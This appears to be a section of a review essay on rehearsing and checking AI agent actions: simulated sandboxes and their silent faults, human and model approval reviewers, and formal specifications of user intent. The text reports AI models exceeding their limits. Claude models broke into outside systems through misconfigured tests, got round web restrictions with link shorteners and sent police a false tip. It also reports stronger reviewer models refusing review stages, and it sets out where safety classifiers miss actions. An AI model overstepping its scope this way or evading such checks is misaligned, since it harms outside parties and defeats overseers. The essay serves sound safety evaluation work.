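A realistic copy of every system an agent uses is expensive to build, so some developers have had a language model imitate the systems instead. *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) describes an early example, ToolEmu, in which a model reads a description of each tool and makes up a response to each of the agent's calls. A developer can then watch the agent carry out a whole task without running any of the real tools. A second model rated how risky the agent's behaviour was. In the original ToolEmu experiments, agents failed more than 20% of the time.

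Made-up responses can be plausible but unrelated to the user's computer. Lin and Milani Fard describe a user who wants to find the five programs using the most processing power and stop them. ToolEmu generates five fictional programs with random identification numbers. Such a rehearsal might show that an agent stops programs without asking first, but it can't show that the busiest program on the user's computer is the company's database.

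Their solution is to run the agent's initial read-only commands for real and give the results to the model that imitates the tools. They assume that reading is safe, but acknowledge that it can expose passwords. Their experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 measured how well a model judged risk when given a description of the danger. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the real data, so it remains unclear how much more accurate that data makes the imitation.

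Simulation works better when it doesn't have to predict a live system. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a written procedure, such as the steps for referring a patient, into a structured workflow for an agent. To check the translation, a language model works through hypothetical cases under both versions and looks for differences. The system scored 16 percentage points lower without its checks, which include these dry runs. Invented patients are good enough here because the aim is to compare two descriptions of the same procedure.

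Sandboxes written in ordinary code can return false data as well. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong, with 415 invented contacts and an agent that emails clients about their investments. The agent could search the contacts, look up portfolios and send emails, which the sandbox wrote to a log instead of sending. During the pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults in the sandbox:

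- If the agent wrote a search in a form the sandbox did not recognise, it got an empty list and no error message, as though nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled the name of a field, the sandbox ignored that condition. A search meant to narrow the list returned the whole database.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so an agent that looked up the wrong client could not tell.
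- Broad searches returned only the 50 contacts who best met the firm's rules. The agent could not reach the people it was not allowed to email, however widely it searched.

None of these faults produced an error, and the last one made the agent look safer than it was. Voroshilov found it by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, and had to throw out 51 runs in all. The analysis had mistakes too. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. A preview can be wrong in the same way even if the sandbox behind it works correctly.

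Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, so the study's favorable claims about its safeguards call for caution. The sandbox faults are more credible because the study lost data to them and reporting them did nothing to promote the product. A company can easily guard against such faults by testing a sandbox before trusting it, using questions with known answers, including some that should fail. If a search on a misspelled column returns 50,000 customers and no error, the company should repair the sandbox before rehearsing anything in it. Voroshilov eventually wrote 15 such checks and ran them before every experiment.

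### Rehearsals that reach live systems

Some rehearsals affect the live system even when they work as designed. While an agent's database transaction is open, other programs have to wait to change any rows it has modified, even if the agent later rolls the transaction back. In Ansible, whoever writes the instructions can mark a step to run for real even in check mode (Ansible's dry run), usually because later steps need its result. Any change that step makes is permanent.

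Poor isolation is more dangerous, because the agent acts on real systems while people believe it can't. The best-documented cases come from AI companies' tests of their own models. These tests measure what a model can do rather than preview an action for a user, but tests and previews both need a sandbox isolated from the outside world.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Such tests require breaking into computers, so actions that would have been acceptable in the simulation became real intrusions.

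Anthropic did not notice the cases at the time. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The search missed some tests that also had internet access, so a fourth case, from January 2026, was not found until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

An ordinary company could make a similar mistake when it rehearses refunds on a copy of its subscription database. If the copied settings still contain the live key for its payment provider, a test refund sends real money to a customer. The preview would look normal, and the company might not discover the error until it checked its bank statement.

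Other tests gave models internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access that was then standard in its cybersecurity tests but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

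Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one form submission, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a real police department a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

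Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, though this is the company's assessment of its own model. It notified each government agency involved. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Better isolation is possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests that had used its own sandbox software and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none that led to a compromise of outside systems.

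But isolation also makes a rehearsal less realistic. An agent cut off from the real web needs imitation websites, and these can have silent faults like the ones in Voroshilov's sandbox. The company faces the same tradeoff with its billing program. If it leaves the program connected during the dry run, customers may receive real emails about cancellations that never happened. If it disconnects the program, the preview leaves the emails out. It could run a copy that writes the emails to a file, but it would have to keep that copy accurate too.

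### When the rehearsal is perfect

Even if the real run matched the preview exactly, 382 of the 412 cancellations would still be wrong for Omar.

Ghosh's proof has the same limitation. It guarantees that a completed transaction satisfies the loss limits whatever happens on the blockchain in the meantime, but it assumes that the policy reflects what the owner wants.

Voroshilov's main experiment, which used the repaired sandbox, shows that a wrong action can look ordinary. The agent's instructions said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, and a simulated manager kept pressing it to reach more people. In 13 of 15 runs, it emailed people it should not have contacted. In one run it emailed 220 people, though only 14 in the database were eligible. Each message had the right figures and an appropriate closing, and the log of recipients was accurate. The firm could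 write only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing, but this rule was not in the emails or the log, so a reader had to know it already to see what was wrong.

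## Does showing the preview to a person or a second model help?

A reviewer can bring knowledge that no dry run produces. Omar knows that he meant payments, so the 20% minimum doesn't apply to his own verdict on the 412 cancellations. A colleague may know the company's handbook, and a second AI model may have access to Omar's emails. But this knowledge helps only if the preview contains something to apply it to and the reviewer reads the preview.

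### What a preview has to show

Many agents show the reviewer a command and little else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command without its effects on files. A prompt to run a script called setup.py, for instance, looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. A preview of this kind for the subscription case might look like this:

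```
UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE last_login < now() - interval '90 days';
Result: UPDATE 412. No errors.
```

Omar may not read SQL, and the number alone gives him no reason to object. The same dry run could produce a much more useful preview:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Your instruction** | "Cancel the subscriptions of inactive customers" |
| **Meaning used** | Inactive = no login for 90 days |
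| **Number affected** | 412 of 50,000 subscriptions |
| **Change** | Status goes from "active" to "cancelled" |
| **Recent payments** | 382 of the 412 paid in the last 90 days |
| **Customers** | Full list with names, last login, last payment and paid-until date |
| **Effects on others** | The billing program will email all 412 tonight |
| **Can it be undone?** | The status can, the emails can't |

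Omar could catch the mistake at the second row, before looking at any customers. If he missed it there, he could still catch it from the 382 recent payments. Ruth could read the same preview and approve it. The list of names also lets either of them find exceptions, such as a customer who has paid a year in advance.

The preview has a payments row only because its designer thought payments might matter, and no preview has room for every fact that might. The row stating the meaning doesn't depend on such a guess, because the agent has already chosen a meaning. Software should work out that row from the command instead of copying it from the agent's summary, because an agent that typed 9 days instead of 90 would probably still describe its command as covering 90.

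*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a preview matter. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know both the restriction and where the file came from.

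The researchers gave each of four previews to 20 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the preview showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description of the action** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| **Exact tool and values** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| **The same, plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
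| **The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the combined statement is uncertain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both fuller previews led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30. Even with the restriction on the screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the requests that broke it.

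### How closely people read

Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which would keep most people alert, while real users mostly see harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to everyday use. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

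A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

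The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue. Part of it may instead occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the late results.

This experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about whether they can check an action against a user's intent. The planted commands were dangerous for nearly anyone, so a tester could refuse them without knowing what a particular user wanted. A person reviewing the 412 cancellations would need to know that. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have known more and had more to lose. They judged the text of a command, so the result doesn't show how well they would have judged a preview of its effects. Anthropic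 also commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it.

Data from real users suggest the same thing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most of the commands are probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because people may reject a plan just to improve it. Still, plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in ordinary language. Omar can correct "Cancel everyone who hasn't logged in for 90 days" more easily in a plan than in a line of SQL.

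People describe their own reviewing habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Most respondents said they looked more closely at certain requests, with 76.6% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% for requests they did not expect. The cancellation command would count as a request to write, but it would hardly surprise Omar.

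### Giving the approval to a second model

Model reviewers are now common. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default mode on every plan. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the counterpart in OpenAI's agent Codex, a separate agent that reviews any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

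Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that checked the agent's actions at launch. Reading files and editing them inside the project didn't require a check. For most other actions, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged one, it reviewed the action again, reasoning step by step. It received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving something, and the results because they might contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore judged a command from its text, without a preview of its effects.

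In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user said to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

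Anthropic later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring unwanted actions, but users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall.

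The classifier did far worse in an independent stress test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each had a clear goal but left open which objects the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the permitted scope. One reason is that 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. But among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose.

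### When a model can judge intent

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests to find out why reviewers miss so many forbidden actions. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, each with its own model reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The reviewers could barely tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer approved 63% of the permitted actions, only nine points more than of the forbidden ones, and that gap could be due to chance. The other two approved a larger share of the forbidden actions than of the permitted ones.

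For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. One request was to delete old test files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The benchmark's answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the reviewer that, so it had to guess, just as a check would have to guess whether Ruth or Omar typed the instruction.

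The researchers then had nine models judge the recorded actions again with different information. The table shows the share of forbidden actions they approved.

| What the reviewer saw | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Request and commands** | 58% | 9% |
| **The same, plus the results of earlier tool calls** | 62% | 2% |
| **The same, plus each target's current owner, status and so on** | 59% | 1% |

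Details about the affected objects helped the reviewer a lot, but only once it knew the rule. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, so even a reviewer who knows that users may cancel only their own jobs can't tell whose job it is. When told the rule, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations if they saw only the commands, and 4% if they also saw the earlier results. A preview for Omar's reviewer would similarly need to include payment dates, even if the reviewer already knew that he meant payments.

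Stating the rule helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules included in the requests, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. But those rules were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers. A user who writes "inactive customers" hasn't given the agent such a rule, and may not notice that one is missing.

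Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the review, and Claude Code treats that refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

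A second model may also misread the instruction the same way the agent did, since models often make the same mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from persuading it, but the reviewer still starts from the same ambiguous instruction.

A reviewer may approve an action even after rating it as poorly authorised. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For nearly all 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible, which bears on how much harm the action could do, not on whether the user had allowed it.

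Model reviewers do much better when the effects themselves reveal the mistake. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox, gives a model a short report of the effects, and keeps or undoes the changes according to the model's verdict. They tested it on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote project files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

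| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation and command** | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| **The same, plus effects predicted by a model** | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| **The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox** | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by blocking most of the safe commands too. In one task, a tool that was supposed to deploy a project also replaced a source file with a short comment. The report showed the file's old and new contents, which was enough for the reviewer to block it. When the researchers left before-and-after contents out of the reports, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

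These twins are the reverse of Ruth and Omar. Their commands look the same but have different effects, so a rehearsal can tell them apart. The reviewer hardly needed to know what the user wanted, because almost nobody wants a deployment tool to destroy source code. When it saw the command and the observed effects but not the conversation, only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked none of the safe twins. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that whether an effect is acceptable depends on the user's task, and that the model can get this wrong. Reviewers can also trust a clean report too much, as happened in Ghosh's test when attackers acted after the simulation.

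### Passing doubtful actions back to the user

One compromise is to have a model flag doubtful actions and let the user decide on those. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried this with people who don't work in software, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

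One group of participants reviewed every action and approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that were unrequested. These participants saw fewer prompts but were no stricter, approving 46.1% of the unrequested actions.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

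Some of these approvals may have been sensible. More than 80% of the participants in each group who saw the request let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. It is harder to explain why about a quarter of the first two groups let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. But the day was invented, and none of the participants' own homes, money or messages were at stake.

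Sending every doubtful action to the user may be less safe than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that beyond some point, sending more actions for review makes the outcome worse. The paper didn't test this on people, but the result fits the fall in the testers' refusals from 17% to 5%. A company would do better to save its managers' attention for rare actions with large effects. The subscription command is a good candidate because it might run a few times a year and affects hundreds of customers. Omar also needs only a few seconds to see that "no login for 90 days" is not what he meant.

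## Can a formal specification supply the missing standard?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, model reviewers approved far fewer forbidden actions after being told the rule. A user could even have the rules written precisely enough for software to check a dry run against them. Lahiri calls translating a user's informal wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and argues that the reliability of AI-written code depends on it.

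Such specifications vary in how much they cover. A test covers one case. It might require, for example, that a customer who logged in and paid yesterday keep her subscription. An assertion is a condition that software checks every time a program runs. In languages such as Dafny, developers can write a fuller specification and have software prove that a program meets it for every possible input. Some specifications are complete enough for software to generate the program from them, and Lahiri describes a system that did this for 20 standard network formats. Detailed public documents already existed for those formats, but a one-line instruction has no such documents to draw on.

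The cancellation command will run once, on one database, so a script that checks a few assertions after the dry run is usually enough. A proof is more useful when the state may change before the real run, as it can with Ghosh's wallet.

### Writing the specification

A precondition states what must be true before an action runs, and a postcondition states what must be true afterwards. A frame condition states what the action must leave alone. Dafny has notation for all three, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. For the cancellation, they could be:

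| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| **Precondition** | Every subscription is either active or cancelled, and belongs to a known customer |
| **Postcondition** | A subscription is newly cancelled if and only if it was active and its customer is inactive |
| **Frame condition** | The action changes nothing else |

For a subscription s, let A(s) mean that it was active before the run, I(s) that its customer is inactive, and N(s) that the run newly cancelled it. The postcondition is then

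N(s) ⇔ A(s) ∧ I(s)

To check this, a script has to save each subscription's status before the run and compare it with the status afterward. Model-written checks sometimes fail to save the earlier values. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) gives the example of a function that reads a quoted phrase and should then move its reading position forward. One generated check used the position after the run on both sides of the comparison, so it could not detect whether the position had moved.

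The frame condition rules out deleted records, altered prices and payments to strangers without anyone listing them. Taken literally, it also forbids harmless changes, such as the database updating each row's last-modified time. It would also forbid the billing program's 412 emails, which the manager may want. Someone has to write these exceptions, and the script can compare only the systems it can access.

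With Ruth's definition of "inactive", this specification would expose a command that used 9 days instead of 90, reversed the comparison or also deleted the customers' records. To write it, Ruth would also have to decide whether someone who has never logged in counts as inactive.

Omar can agree with the whole table and still disagree with Ruth about I(s). Ruth defines it as no login for 90 days, and by that definition the agent's dry run has no violations. Omar defines it as no payment for 90 days, and the same dry run then has 389 violations (382 wrong cancellations and 7 missed ones). If the agent fills in the definition from its own reading, the check passes and Omar's customers lose their subscriptions. But the specification at least reduces the dispute to one line, which Omar can read without knowing SQL.

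### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if it allows a result the user would reject, and too strong if it forbids one the user would accept. If Omar requires only that everyone whose subscription ends has gone 90 days without paying, the specification is too weak, because a command that cancels nobody satisfies it. Requiring that exactly 37 subscriptions end is both too weak and too strong, because it allows the agent to cancel any 37 subscriptions and forbids the right result if one of the 37 customers he meant pays before the real run.

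Researchers call these faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but they disagree about which is which. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if the user intended everything it allows. Barr and colleagues use the word the same way for oracles. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects a correct result. Dai and colleagues would therefore call a specification that is too weak unsound, while Lahiri would call it incomplete.

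Even experts can easily miss that a specification is too weak. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) examined a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements two lists share. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", the highest of three grades. But an empty result satisfies both requirements even when the lists share elements, because it has no elements that could violate them.

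Lahiri's tool found the weakness by testing the specification on wrong answers. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct answer is the shared elements, 4 and 5. The tool replaced that answer with several wrong ones and used Dafny's verifier to check each against the specification. The specification rejected a result containing only 6 but allowed results containing only 4 or only 5. Its score, the share of wrong answers it rejected, was 0.6.

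The remedy is to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The subscription postcondition uses "if and only if" for the same reason. With "only if" alone, the postcondition would not detect the 7 customers the agent missed.

The tool could process 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. At least two others rated "strong" were also too weak. One specification, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, allowed any answer at least that large. The tool also exposed errors in the tests, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) likewise reports that test cases are good at revealing incomplete postconditions.

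This method depends on someone supplying correct answers. Omar could supply one by naming a customer who pays every month, never logs in, and should stay. That example would show that the login-based specification is wrong.

### How well models write specifications

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on 525 real bugs from Java projects. GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, wrote postconditions for the affected functions from the comments in the code, sometimes with the faulty code as well. A postcondition caught a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. Across both models and all prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt, which used GPT-4, caught 47.

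One of the 64 bugs was in a function that splits text into lines. The function's comment gave the maximum line length, and GPT-4 turned that into a check. The faulty function failed the check because it produced lines that were too long. GPT-4 could write this check because a programmer had already written down the rule.

A correct postcondition may still check very little. On simpler Python problems, postconditions that checked only the type of a result exposed 14% of faulty programs on average, while those that checked an arithmetic equation exposed 82%.

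Zhang, Wang and Zhai later trained a small model for the same job, and its postconditions revealed 80 of 726 Java bugs, or 11%. The two studies used different sets of bugs, so their similar rates do not show that progress has stopped.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used test cases as feedback to train a model to write specifications for self-contained programming problems. The specifications were in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Training raised the share of 300 problems for which at least one of four attempts was acceptable from 14% to 84%. Each reference specification for these problems had a version for proofs and a version that software could run. Experts who reviewed the reference material found errors in 21 problems. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions, so a proof that the versions agreed could not have revealed them.

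Models are still worse at writing specifications than solutions. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) reports lower pass rates for specifications and gives an example of a model that solved a problem but wrote a specification that rejected a valid answer. Simple scoring can also overstate models' accuracy. In *LiveFMBench*, Lin, Tian and Lu (2026) found that accuracy on C programs fell by about 20% once they excluded specifications that had tricked the proving software or ignored the surrounding code.

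### Checks that agents write

Software functions are usually better documented than a manager's request, so *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. Agents received an instruction and access to the environment, then wrote a program to pass or fail any proposed solution. The 222 tasks included tool calls, changes to stored data and repairs to software. The researchers tested the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

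| Author of the check | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| **Kimi K3** | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| **Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini** | 21.1% | 89.5% |
| **A check that fails everything** | 0% | 100% |

All 19 models in the main comparison wrote checks that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Many of the checks, like the one in the last row, rejected every solution. In the detailed records for nine models, such checks accounted for 88% to 96% of the valid solutions that each model's checks wrongly rejected. On tasks where the result is a change in stored data, as in the subscription case, the checks accepted an average of 28% of valid solutions, the lowest rate for any type of task, compared with 79% for tool calls.

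In one task, a bank's agent had to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The model that wrote the check listed the tools the agent could use, but left out a permitted read-only query of the customer's past disputes. As a result, the check rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had submitted it without ever getting a correct solution to pass.

Other agents did test their checks, and the checks passed, but only on solutions that fit the agents' own mistaken assumptions. Yin and colleagues suggest also testing checks on solutions that differ in ways the task permits. In the subscription case, an agent could test whether its check accepts both a single command and a script that cancels customers one at a time.

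Suppose 90 of every 100 proposed actions are right, and a check has GPT-6 Astra's rates. It would approve about 61 right actions and fewer than one wrong one, so its approval would be good evidence that an action was right. But it would also hold up the other 29 right actions, so the company might soon switch it off.

Those rates would not carry over to Omar's case. The benchmark's invalid solutions broke requirements that the check's author could find in the instruction or the environment, and "inactive means no payment" is in neither. Even experienced benchmark designers write faulty checks. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of errors in the source benchmarks, and in 35 of those 45 the software counted skipped tests as passes.

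### Comparing two formal versions

A developer with no correct specification to compare against can have a model write many specifications and choose the most common one. Dai and colleagues show how this fails on a small problem, which is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, 8 shared an error that allowed −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct. Choosing the most common one selected the faulty version, which would accept a program that wrongly returned −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3.

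They instead have the model write the specification twice, in two artificial languages. Both languages can express the right answer, but they structure it differently, so the model can't simply copy the structure of one version into the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

The table compares this method with voting, across three model settings. A specification counts as correct if it rejected no right answers in the tests and exposed every faulty program.

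| | Most common version | Two languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted specifications that were correct, simpler problems** | 42–70% | 52–81% |
| **The same, harder problems** | 28–61% | 50–69% |
| **Simpler problems with an accepted specification** | 73% | 30% |
| **Harder problems with an accepted specification** | 49% | 9% |

The new method is more reliable mainly because it gives no answer to most problems. Abstaining this often is reasonable, since the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the simpler problems and 13% of the harder ones, so voting must often have accepted a wrong specification.

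Using two languages reduces shared errors but does not remove them. On the simpler problems, two wrong specifications matched 25% of the time when written in the same language and 22% of the time when written in different languages. On the harder problems, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

Disagreement between the specifications was informative in one case. The problem was to decide whether one word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another, but the problem statement didn't specify the answer when the first word is empty. In one language, 8 of 10 specifications required "false", and in the other all 10 required "true". Dai and colleagues regard this as a decision for the user and note that comparing the specifications can't settle it.

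People or models may also implement a specification in the same way because they share an industry default, as *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) points out. The paper includes a control group that gets no specification. A company could run a similar control by removing the definition of "inactive" from its instructions. If every agent still judges inactivity by logins, their earlier agreement was not evidence that the definition determined their choice.

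### What a proof leaves out

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a proof of correctness, which proves that a program meets its specification, shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Smith proposed calling this "relative consistency".

The paper's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. Its specification requires numbers A and B with A × B = C. For 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, and a proof confirms that this meets the specification. The user then adds that neither factor may be 1, but a program can still meet the specification by returning −1 and −14.

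A specification for a refrigerator can accept bad machines and reject good ones. If it covers only temperature, power, price and volume, it allows a machine that weighs a ton or flings objects across the kitchen when the door opens. If it requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees at all times, a good refrigerator fails the specification when someone unplugs it or puts a hot toaster inside. People who sign a contract for refrigerators rely on common sense in such cases.

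Smith's deeper objection is that both the program and the specification describe a simplified model of the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification would have left it out too, and a proof would not have revealed the omission. Simulations have the same weakness, in Smith's view, because they test a program against the model without checking whether the model matches the world.

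A dry run on a copy of the live database is less prone to this problem than an invented war game, because it uses real records. But those records are also a model of the customers. Suppose the company's phone app doesn't update the date of a customer's last login. Then Ruth's definition, the dry run and the real run would all agree, and customers who use the app every day would lose their subscriptions.

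Smith still saw some use in specifications, writing that trying to prove something often exposes careless assumptions. Some of the paper is now out of date. In 1985, developers could verify programs of at most a few hundred lines, whereas the verified systems studied in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines.

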